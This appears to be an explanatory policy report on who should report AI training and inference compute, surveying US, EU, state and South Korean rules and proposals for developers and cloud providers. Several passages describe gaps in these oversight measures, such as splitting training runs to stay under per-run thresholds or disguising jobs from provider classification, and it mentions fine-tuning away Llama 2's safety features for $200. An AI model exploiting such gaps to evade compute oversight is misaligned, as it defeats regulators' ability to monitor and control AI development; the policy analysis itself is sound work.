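# Who should report the compute used at each stage of the AI lifecycle, and how developers and compute providers would share the data

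## What is AI compute, who uses it at each stage, and why would anyone want it reported?

Compute reporting means telling a government, an auditor or the public how much computation goes into building and running AI models. The reports could come from AI developers, which train models or have them trained, or from compute providers, the cloud companies and data-centre operators that give others access to AI chips. Some companies are both. A developer knows what a computing job was for, while a provider knows how many chips it rented out, to whom and for how long. Much of the disagreement over who should report what starts from this difference in knowledge.

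### Operations, chips and hours

"Compute" refers both to computation and to the chips that supply it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the peak rate of Nvidia's H800 data-centre chip as about 989 trillion FLOP/s. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 31 million years to do what that chip can do in one second.

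Real jobs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data, for one another and for engineers to restart whatever has failed. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak operations that a job actually performs. A chip-hour is one chip allotted to one customer for one hour. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that cloud customers often pay by the chip-hour, so providers already keep count. The quantities fit together like this:

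operations performed = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Sastry and colleagues use an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They assume Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s and 30 per cent utilisation. Each chip then performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of that size would take nearly 19 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for eleven weeks. At their price of $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost about $100 million.

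A provider would have to do this calculation in reverse. It has a record of 19 million chip-hours on a known chip, but it doesn't know the utilisation unless it measures what the chips were doing. Denain and Wu assume a range of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, the first and usually largest training run. Across that range, the same chip-hours could correspond to a run of anywhere from 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

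So there are three different numbers that people call compute, and anyone who files a report has to be clear about which one it contains:

- Capacity is the stock of chips an organisation owns or has at its disposal. Chips differ in speed, so the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), converts them into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak rates. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.
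- Use is the number of chip-hours consumed over some period.
- A training total is the sum of operations that went into one model, under a stated counting rule. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose, wants this figure to one significant digit and across all stages of training, according to the definitions in *What Carries Forward?* (2026). It scores the amount and type of hardware, and the name of the compute provider, as separate items.

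A cluster's capacity shows whether it could have trained a given model, but not whether it did. If a developer splits one model's training across three providers, each provider's records will show far less compute than the training used in total.

### Who knows what at each stage

Whether a developer owns or rents its chips determines whether there is one set of records or two. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with very large fleets of chips, but each uses only part of its parent's fleet.

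These arrangements keep changing. SpaceX trains models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and to Google, which is itself a provider. If Google placed a customer's job on those chips, SpaceX would know where the chips are and that Google has them, but perhaps nothing about the customer. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. For now it rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* lists as both suppliers and rivals. Presumably this rivalry gives a developer some reason to tell its provider no more than it must.

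Work on a model begins with experiments and design. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Most development spending goes to this stage. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. They put the share for final runs at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Three companies is a small sample. Experiments also tend to run at lower utilisation than final runs, so they may account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

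At this stage, a provider sees a stream of jobs of all sizes on one customer's account. Only the developer can tell which trial contributed to which model, and even the developer may find the jobs awkward to sort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) judges that leading companies probably track their compute meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure, and that assigning it to categories is the hard part.

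Pre-training is easier for a provider to notice. A large run needs months of planning and dedicated hardware, so the provider learns early that one customer wants many chips at once. Once the run starts, the provider knows the chip type, the hours and how the chips are networked. It may also be able to tell training from other work. Sastry and colleagues note that training clusters typically read data stored on site, while clusters that serve customers need constant internet traffic. The provider doesn't know what the model is, what data went into it or how many times the developer reused that data. It can learn little of this from the chips, which receive only a sequence of very low-level instructions.

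In post-training, the developer trains the model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that post-training typically takes much less compute than pre-training. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model to produce attempts, so Denain and Wu assign it a lower utilisation. This makes the provider's chip-hours an even rougher guide to operations here, and the work may look to the provider much like serving customers.

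Post-training also brings in another party, the modifier, which is an organisation that further trains a model somebody else developed. Sastry and colleagues cite a case in which Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 Chat model (the numbers that make up a trained model), and researchers then removed its safety features by fine-tuning it with one chip and $200. Such a modifier knows exactly how much compute it added but may have no figure for the earlier training. The original developer may never learn of the change. If the modifier rented its chip, the provider has a record of one small job among thousands.

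The last stage is inference, running the trained model to produce outputs. The company that deploys the model, often its developer, knows who its users are and what product the model is part of. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable chips can run a copy, and the developer has no record of it.

The share of compute that goes to inference depends on whose compute is counted. Sastry and colleagues hold that most AI compute serves inference, and cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business of 90 per cent of its workload, but they are describing the whole industry, including web search and voice recognition. The share is lower at the leading developers. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of its $8.95 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the first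 half of 2026 on serving customers, Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use of Claude. Anthropic runs all of its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. A compute provider would have a hard time reconstructing that split from its own records.

### What the reports would be for

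The argument for early notice is that the size of a planned training run is known before the run starts. A government might prefer to regulate AI systems by what they can do, but according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), people often learn this only after the developer has trained the system, or even deployed it. Before the United States introduced a notification duty in October 2023, its government typically found out about new advanced models from the public announcement, according to Sastry and colleagues. The notice has to come from the developer, because nobody else knows that the run is planned or how big it will be. A provider's reservations could serve as a backup signal, but a poor one if the developer splits the job between providers or owns its chips.

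Provider records can help check compliance because they don't come from the developer being checked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on compute figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to use a provider's records, which is to add up all the declared and verified uses of a data centre's chips, subtract the total from the computation the chips could have done, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a hidden training run.

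The comparison needs capacity from the chip owner, use from the provider and training totals from the developer, and the three won't match exactly even when everyone is honest. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A developer that leaves out these repeats might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who didn't know about the repeats would find 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP unaccounted for, half the declared total.

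Sastry and colleagues add that provider reports can help after something has gone wrong. If investigators can trace harmful output to a particular model, the provider hosting it can shut the system down and help identify who deployed it.

For tracking the industry as a whole, reports from chip owners would be more useful than reports from AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably accounted for less than half, so reports from these developers alone would probably miss most of it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at that date, so capacity reports from these five companies would cover most of the world's stock. Those reports would not show how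 much of it each AI lab has, which is what outsiders know least about. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, mainly because Google's internal allocation is unknown.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that accurate data on compute use would help in weighing the environmental impact of training and deployment. A training total may leave out the electricity that chips draw during failed jobs and while idle. The data-centre operator has the electricity meter, so it is the natural source, but it would need the developer's help to assign the electricity to a particular model. A developer's capacity figure is a weak substitute for metered consumption. OpenAI has disclosed that its compute fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, but those figures describe how much power the fleet can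 draw at one moment, not how much electricity it consumed over the year.

### Where the idea came from

Much of this had already been proposed, more tentatively, in 2020. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways AI developers could support their claims with evidence. Researchers at the time often voluntarily published the compute behind their results, but they had no standard method for measuring it, so readers could not easily compare figures. Developers mixed different kinds of chips in one project, used number formats of different precision (an 8-bit operation demands less of the hardware than a 64-bit one) and built on already trained models.

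They proposed a modest remedy, in which one or more AI labs would account for the compute in a single project in great detail, then report on whether others could do the same. They thought this could help auditors, because an auditor who found that an organisation had far more computing power than its declared project needed might uncover unreported activities. They also thought standardisation might succeed, because a growing share of the work took place in very large cloud data centres, where a small number of companies could adopt a common practice.

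They wrote that detailed accounting costs money and that it was unclear what would count as success, so they did not advocate "requiring uniformly comprehensive compute reporting". They also did not settle who should see the reports, since companies would want to protect commercial secrets and government labs would have security concerns. They suggested only that auditors or independent verifiers might have a role.

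Sastry and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, published theirs in February 2024. By then the United States required reporting above certain thresholds, under an October 2023 order whose duties lapsed in January 2025. They present mandatory reporting by both cloud providers and developers as one of several ways for governments to see what is happening in AI. They leave open whether governments should adopt it, and say they disagree about which measures are desirable. Their reason for including providers is that most AI development happens on rented chips, so a regulator learns little from knowing who owns them. This is why they are interested in know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who its customer is and who controls that customer.

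Measurement was still a problem, because methods for quantifying training compute were, according to Sastry and colleagues, "not yet fully standardized". Mandatory reporting also made the question of who could see the data more pressing. A regulator that gathered everyone's figures in one place would have information about the whole frontier of AI development, which Sastry and colleagues expected to attract both commercial and state spies. They also worried that an official who had read the reports could go to work for a competitor of the firms that filed them.

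## What have laws and proposals asked developers to report?

Most government AI rules that mention compute use a model's training total only to decide which developers they cover. A developer whose model uses more than a set number of operations in training has to notify an agency or publish safety documents. The developer therefore needs to know the total but doesn't have to report it. A few rules also require developers to report the total.

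A regulator learns less from a notice that a model is above a compute threshold than from a report of the compute used. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer would give the same notice for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ as for 10²⁷. If the developer gives no notice, it may have stayed below the threshold or left part of the training out of its sum, and the agency has no figure to check. Without a reported figure, an inspector also could not subtract declared training from a data centre's capacity.

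In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created a federal reporting duty, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made it a standing regulation (Federal Register, 2024). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to report the compute figure itself. California, New York and South Korea have since passed laws with compute thresholds. In Congress, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would each set a national threshold. Outside government, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed national databases with the compute figure as a standard entry in *AI Model Registries*.

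| Instrument | Who is covered | What the developer reports | Training total included? | To whom, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Developers of "dual-use" models above 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security, control of weights, safety tests | Not named | Commerce Department, on an ongoing basis | Ended January 2025 |
| Commerce's proposed rule (US) | US persons with a training run above 10²⁶, current or planned | A notice, then answers on the same topics | Not named, but Commerce could ask | Commerce, every quarter; answers within 30 days | Proposal only |
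| EU AI Act, notification | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | In effect, yes | European Commission, within two weeks | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | General-purpose models, except some open-source ones | How the developer built and trained the model | Yes | EU and national authorities, on request | Applies since August 2025 |
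| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model report, incidents | No | The public and a state agency | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ | Safety framework, incidents | No | The public and the state | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI systems above 10²⁶ | Results of safety measures | No | Science ministry | In force since January 2026 |
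| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (US) | AI systems above 10²⁶ | Code, data, weights, training details | On request | Energy Department, before deployment | Pending |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Models above 10²⁶; more duties by revenue and spending | Model report, registration, risk summaries, incidents | No | The public and Commerce; at deployment, yearly and quarterly | Pending, under revision |
| McKernon and colleagues' registry | Models more capable than those of 2024 | Model, training, security and test results | Yes | National registry, before deployment; review twice a year | Research proposal |

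### The American duty of 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order also set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commerce could change the conditions as technology advanced.

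Companies above the threshold had to report on their current and planned training, how they protected it, and who owned and held the model's weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and anything else bearing on safety or national security. The order did not specifically list the number of operations that went into a model. The only compute figure it named was the capacity of very large computing clusters, which their owners had to report.

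The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require reports and inspect records to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce therefore had to explain why national defence required information about AI models. It argued in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, signal-intelligence equipment and security software already use AI and would come to depend on the most capable models. It said the government needed to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for defence work, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. This probably explains why the questions tend to be about testing and security, which are hard to judge from the total compute used in training.

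Commerce began by issuing a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls and defence-industry surveys, calls it a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The bureau had received initial answers from major developers and compute providers by the time it proposed the permanent rule that September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

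Under the proposed rule, a company would email the bureau by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete filing, and seven days to answer follow-up questions unless it obtained an extension. A company that no longer did large runs would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

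This gives the government advance notice of runs planned well ahead. A company that intends in March to start training on 1 September would have to say so by 15 April. If the government's questions reached it on 1 May, the answers would be due by the end of that month, three months before the run. But a company that decides on 20 April to start on 1 May would not have to give notice until 15 July, after a ten-week run had ended. Large runs usually need longer planning than that, so the gap may matter little in practice, though a company that already had the chips could use it.

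The trigger also applied to a single training run, not to the total compute that went into a model over several runs. The definition of training covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the text has no rule on adding separate runs together. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and later 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning could argue that neither run passed 10²⁶, although the model had taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total. Only "covered U.S. persons" had to report, meaning citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and individuals in the United States. A foreign company training from abroad on rented American chips would not have had to file as a developer.

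The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies, all well resourced, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. This estimate is little help in judging how much work it would take to report total training compute, because the rule didn't clearly require that. The bureau could have asked for that total without changing the regulation, because its questions had to address the order's topics but "may not be limited to" them.

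### What became of the proposed rule

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. That ended the instruction to Commerce but did not by itself withdraw the proposed rule, which follows a separate regulatory process.

The AI reporting rule was still on the bureau's agenda in spring 2025, listed under "Final Rule Stage", according to the copy reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The listing is weaker evidence than that label suggests that the bureau intended to finish the rule, because at least four other items on the same agenda were later withdrawn, including a rule on brain-computer interfaces, according to a 2026 digest by a trade law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*.

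The reporting rule does not appear in that digest as pending, completed or withdrawn, but the digest covers only rules that affect international trade, so the rule may not belong there. The Department of Commerce's plan for fiscal year 2026, the *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, doesn't mention it either. The plan does discuss the regulations that include defence-industry surveys, but the only change it names there is a process for copper tariffs. Since the plan highlights only the most important actions, the omission suggests that the rule is not a priority, but doesn't show that Commerce has withdrawn it.

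Secondary trackers can't settle the rule's current status. The policy database AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as not finalised, but its summary is based on a copy from November 2024. Commerce proposed the rule, and the record contains no sign of a final version and no clear sign of a formal withdrawal. Whether it is pending or withdrawn, developers don't have to comply with it, because a proposed rule isn't binding.

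A later administration could probably order another survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Defense Production Act in force. Commerce relied on that Act and on a 2012 presidential delegation, both separate from the revoked order. This time, the administration could also ask developers for the total compute used in training.

### The European Union reaches the figure

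The EU's AI Act uses compute to help decide which models face extra duties, and it also requires developers to report it. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, a tenth of the American threshold. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

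The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. According to the Act's preamble, a developer can know this before training ends. The company that decides on 20 April to begin a very large run would have to notify the Commission by early May rather than mid-July. The deadline depends on when a plan becomes firm enough to count as knowledge, so the developer has some discretion over when to notify.

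The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. For a threshold stated in FLOP, that presumably means an estimate of total training compute, or enough data to calculate one. A developer can accept that its model meets the threshold and still argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on several criteria that include training compute and the number of users.

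The Act's technical documentation rules more clearly require a compute figure, and they also apply to general-purpose models well below 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Annex XI, developers must document the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. Developers must keep the documentation up to date and provide it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority. The Act separately lists what developers must give companies that build products on their models, and that list does not include training compute.

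The Commission has also endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's model documentation form has entries for the amount of training compute and how it was measured. Separate Commission guidelines explain how to count compute. A developer that doesn't sign the code still has to keep the documentation.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, though developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not impose fines in the first year, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore obtain an actual compute figure, which regulators can't do under the American laws in the table, but it relies on the developer to supply that figure.

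### State laws and South Korea

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, returns to the 10²⁶ threshold. It counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so it would cover the example of 8 × 10²⁵ plus 4 × 10²⁵ operations. When a developer deploys a new model above the threshold, it must publish a report with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require developers to include the training total in any of these documents.

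An outsider can infer from a report under SB 53 that the developer probably considers the model to be above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a company may publish the same kind of report for a smaller model out of habit or caution. The state has no filing from which to tell how far above the threshold a model is, or how close a model below it came.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar design and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as closely related state statutes on frontier safety, but this doesn't establish whether SB 315 requires a compute figure.

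South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a training compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10²⁶ FLOP. An operator whose AI system passes it has to identify and reduce risks over the system's life, set up a way of managing safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The submission covers this safety work, and the training total determines whether the operator has to submit anything, as in California.

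### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would bring the state model to the federal level. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-author. The bill covers developers once they start training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, like SB 53, counts later training toward that total. It does not require them to announce that training has begun, and their first report on the model comes at deployment. The report's eleven items range from a way to contact the developer to the results of catastrophic-risk assessments, but do not include a compute figure.

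Larger developers would also have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, renew every year, and send summaries of the risks from internal use about every three months. Without a current registration they could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and each day of violation could cost them $10,000. The form covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not its models or the total compute used to train them. Commerce would know which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, but would need other information to check whether they had counted their compute correctly.

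An outside auditor might see the compute figure. Each large developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework, and the auditor would have access to all records reasonably necessary for the audit. Because the framework has to apply to every model above the threshold, a careful auditor would presumably want to know how the developer decided which models those were. But the audit report doesn't have to include the compute totals, and the developer can redact trade secrets from the copy it sends to the government.

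The version before the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but gives no power to lower it. This seems a mistake, because advances in algorithmic efficiency are among the factors that the Under Secretary must consider. If better methods let developers reach the same dangerous capability with a third of the operations, a model that would once have been covered could slip below 10²⁶, and only Congress could bring it back. (The Under Secretary has to review the threshold at least every two years, but only to decide whether it should go up.)

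The July text would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so a state probably couldn't add the training total to its developers' filings. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents, and disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The reported additions don't include a training total. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

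The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is more intrusive. Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. The department could request a system's code, training data and weights, along with detailed information about its training. That could include the compute total, though the bill doesn't name it. A regulator with the weights and training data could also make a rough estimate of the compute, since the computation for a standard training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. This would give the government a better check than a reported total alone, but developers would have to disclose far more confidential information.

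### Revenue and spending as tests

Several of these rules depend on the company's size as well as on the model, to spare small developers the more expensive duties. SB 53 uses one year's revenue to measure size. The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years, and counts affiliated companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and must also hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment.

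A developer has to pass both tests to move up a tier. A company that had spent $3 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay at the lowest level, with no duty to register, publish a safety framework or undergo an audit. Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025 would have covered this company, because it suggested including developers with either annual revenue of around $100 million or annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion. Leaving a model unsold does not make it safer, and an AI lab can raise money from investors for years before it sells anything.

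Spending is also only a rough proxy for training compute. At the utilisation and price that Sastry and colleagues assumed for GPT-4, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 93 million chip-hours and costs about $520 million. At $2 per chip-hour instead of $5.60, it would cost under $190 million. A developer could therefore pass the compute threshold once at the higher price, or several times at the lower one, without spending $1 billion. A company could also spend billions on salaries, experiments and failed runs without ever training a model above 10²⁶ operations, and the bill would then not apply to it.

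One advantage of measuring spending is that companies already keep accounts of it and auditors already check them. The bill counts AI development spending whether a company records it as an expense or as an investment, which prevents some accounting manipulation. The spending must still be "attributable" to AI development, so the difficulty of dividing up a shared pool of chips remains.

### A registry with the figure in it

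McKernon and colleagues wanted governments to have the compute figure routinely. They argue that registration is often the first legal step in other industries, because a regulator can't enforce rules against a product or company that it doesn't know exists. One of their examples is REACH, the European chemicals regulation, which requires anyone supplying more than one tonne of a substance a year to register it and submit information about its uses and safety. When they wrote, AI had no comparable requirement, and governments depended on what developers volunteered.

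They describe their registry as minimal. It would not require a licence or set mandatory safety standards, and developers would mostly report information they already had. Before releasing a qualifying model to the public, a developer would enter the model's size, its training data, a general description of its architecture and hardware, its security measures and its test results. The entry would also include the compute used in training, retraining and post-training. The developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

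That review would be especially useful for tracking compute. If a developer released a model in January and put it through a large round of reinforcement learning in March, the next review should add the operations from that round to the register. Under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, a significant change to a model may require a new public report, but the report would not show how much compute the change used.

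Enforcement would rely largely on customers, because companies that use frontier models would have to verify that the models were registered. An unregistered model would therefore be hard to sell. Developers would also face fines set as a percentage of their annual turnover. Customer checks would work well for commercial products but would not cover models that developers keep for their own use. A registry that opens an entry at public deployment would also not give the early warning of planned training runs that the executive order was meant to provide.

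To limit the work involved, McKernon and colleagues also propose letting developers group their models into families and maintain full information only for the most capable members. A government that wants to follow what the best models can do would lose little information, but it would be harder to compare the register with a cloud company's records, which would still include the chip-hours spent on the other members.

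## What have laws and proposals asked compute providers to report?

A cloud company's records also cover customers that have never filed anything with a regulator. A developer that hides a large training run, or doesn't realise that a law applies to it, still has an account with its provider and gets a bill. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a government could learn about many developers by questioning a few firms.

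*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for giving compute providers duties that complement those of developers, whose reports about themselves may be unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use its billing and technical data to tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it used, without reading the customer's code. Reinforcement learning, which can look like inference, has probably made the two harder to tell apart since they wrote.

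Other industries already work this way. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. Banks verify their customers and must act against illicit flows of money. Cloud companies must detect and report child sexual abuse material. Compute reporting differs from that last example because abuse material is evidence of a crime. Large training runs are usually ordinary business, so most of the customers in a provider's compute reports would have done nothing wrong.

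### The case against

A provider's records don't show what a customer is trying to do. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that checking finer details, such as whether a customer ran a particular safety test, would currently require access to its code and data. They hope that "confidential computing" services will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. They also list evasion as an open problem, since a customer that knows how a provider classifies jobs could try to disguise a training run.

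Customers might also move to a country with lighter rules. Heim and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. They also worry that American providers could lose sales abroad, particularly to foreign public bodies, which may not want a supplier that reports on its customers to the US government. Customers with large jobs would presumably find it harder to leave, because few places have tens of thousands of advanced chips free at once, while many can offer a few hundred.

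Reporting also imposes costs, which fall more heavily on small providers because a company needs lawyers and a screening system whether it has ten large customers or a thousand. Heim and colleagues expect little harm to competition because their proposal would cover only providers with large-scale AI infrastructure and customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That holds only if the threshold is high enough. The American rule of November 2026 begins to apply at about 758 H100 chips, which a customer could rent for a year for about $13 million at $2 per chip-hour. A fairly small cloud company could have a customer of that size.

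### Customer checks and the four roles of a provider

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer checks. The checks would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would set with industry and revise as technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim consider this more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time, while the government can't easily take back a chip that has left the country.

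*Governing Through the Cloud*, on which both of them also worked, describes four roles for providers:

- A provider acts as a securer when it protects models, data and infrastructure from theft and attack.
- As a record keeper, it stores high-level information about who used its chips and how much.
- As a verifier, it checks a customer's identity or confirms a claim, for instance that a training run stayed below a legal threshold.
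- As an enforcer, it refuses compute to a customer that has broken the rules.

Heim and colleagues distinguish reporting from record keeping. A provider could store usage records for years and hand them over only when the law required it, perhaps after an incident. That would reveal less about customers than regular reports to the government would, but officials would have to know which records to ask for.

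Enforcement is the most awkward role, because several of the largest providers also build models. A duty to cut off non-compliant customers would give Google or Amazon a say over whether a competitor could continue training. Heim and colleagues would at least apply the same rules inside such companies, so a provider couldn't avoid them by describing its own AI lab's work as internal use. They exclude companies that sell only access to ready-made models, because customers of those companies can't decide what to run on the chips.

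### The order of 2023 and what followed

Executive Order 14110, which also created the developer duties of 2023 to 2025, required any company that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it contained. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That peak equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate, or half as many at their 8-bit rate, and the order didn't specify which rate to use. Commerce's proposed rule of September 2024 would have kept the 10²⁰ threshold and raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. The cluster reports would not have included any information about who was renting the chips.

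The order told the Commerce Department to write rules on foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the people who ultimately own it. Providers would also have to report to Commerce if they had "knowledge" that a transaction with a foreign person had resulted, or could result, in training a large AI model that might assist malicious cyber activity. They would have 15 days to report who the customer was, how it paid, and details of the training run, including its expected dates and an estimate of the number of operations.

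So the proposal explicitly asked for the total compute used in training, which the order had not done for developers. It isn't clear how the provider would have got this figure. It could have asked the customer and passed the customer's claim on to the government, or estimated the total from chip-hours with a wide margin of error. The provider would have found it even harder to judge whether a model might help with cyberattacks. Commerce planned to publish technical conditions for which models counted, but a provider could probably have applied them only if they depended mainly on size.

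The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on training runs, but it didn't affect the separate order on identity checks, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

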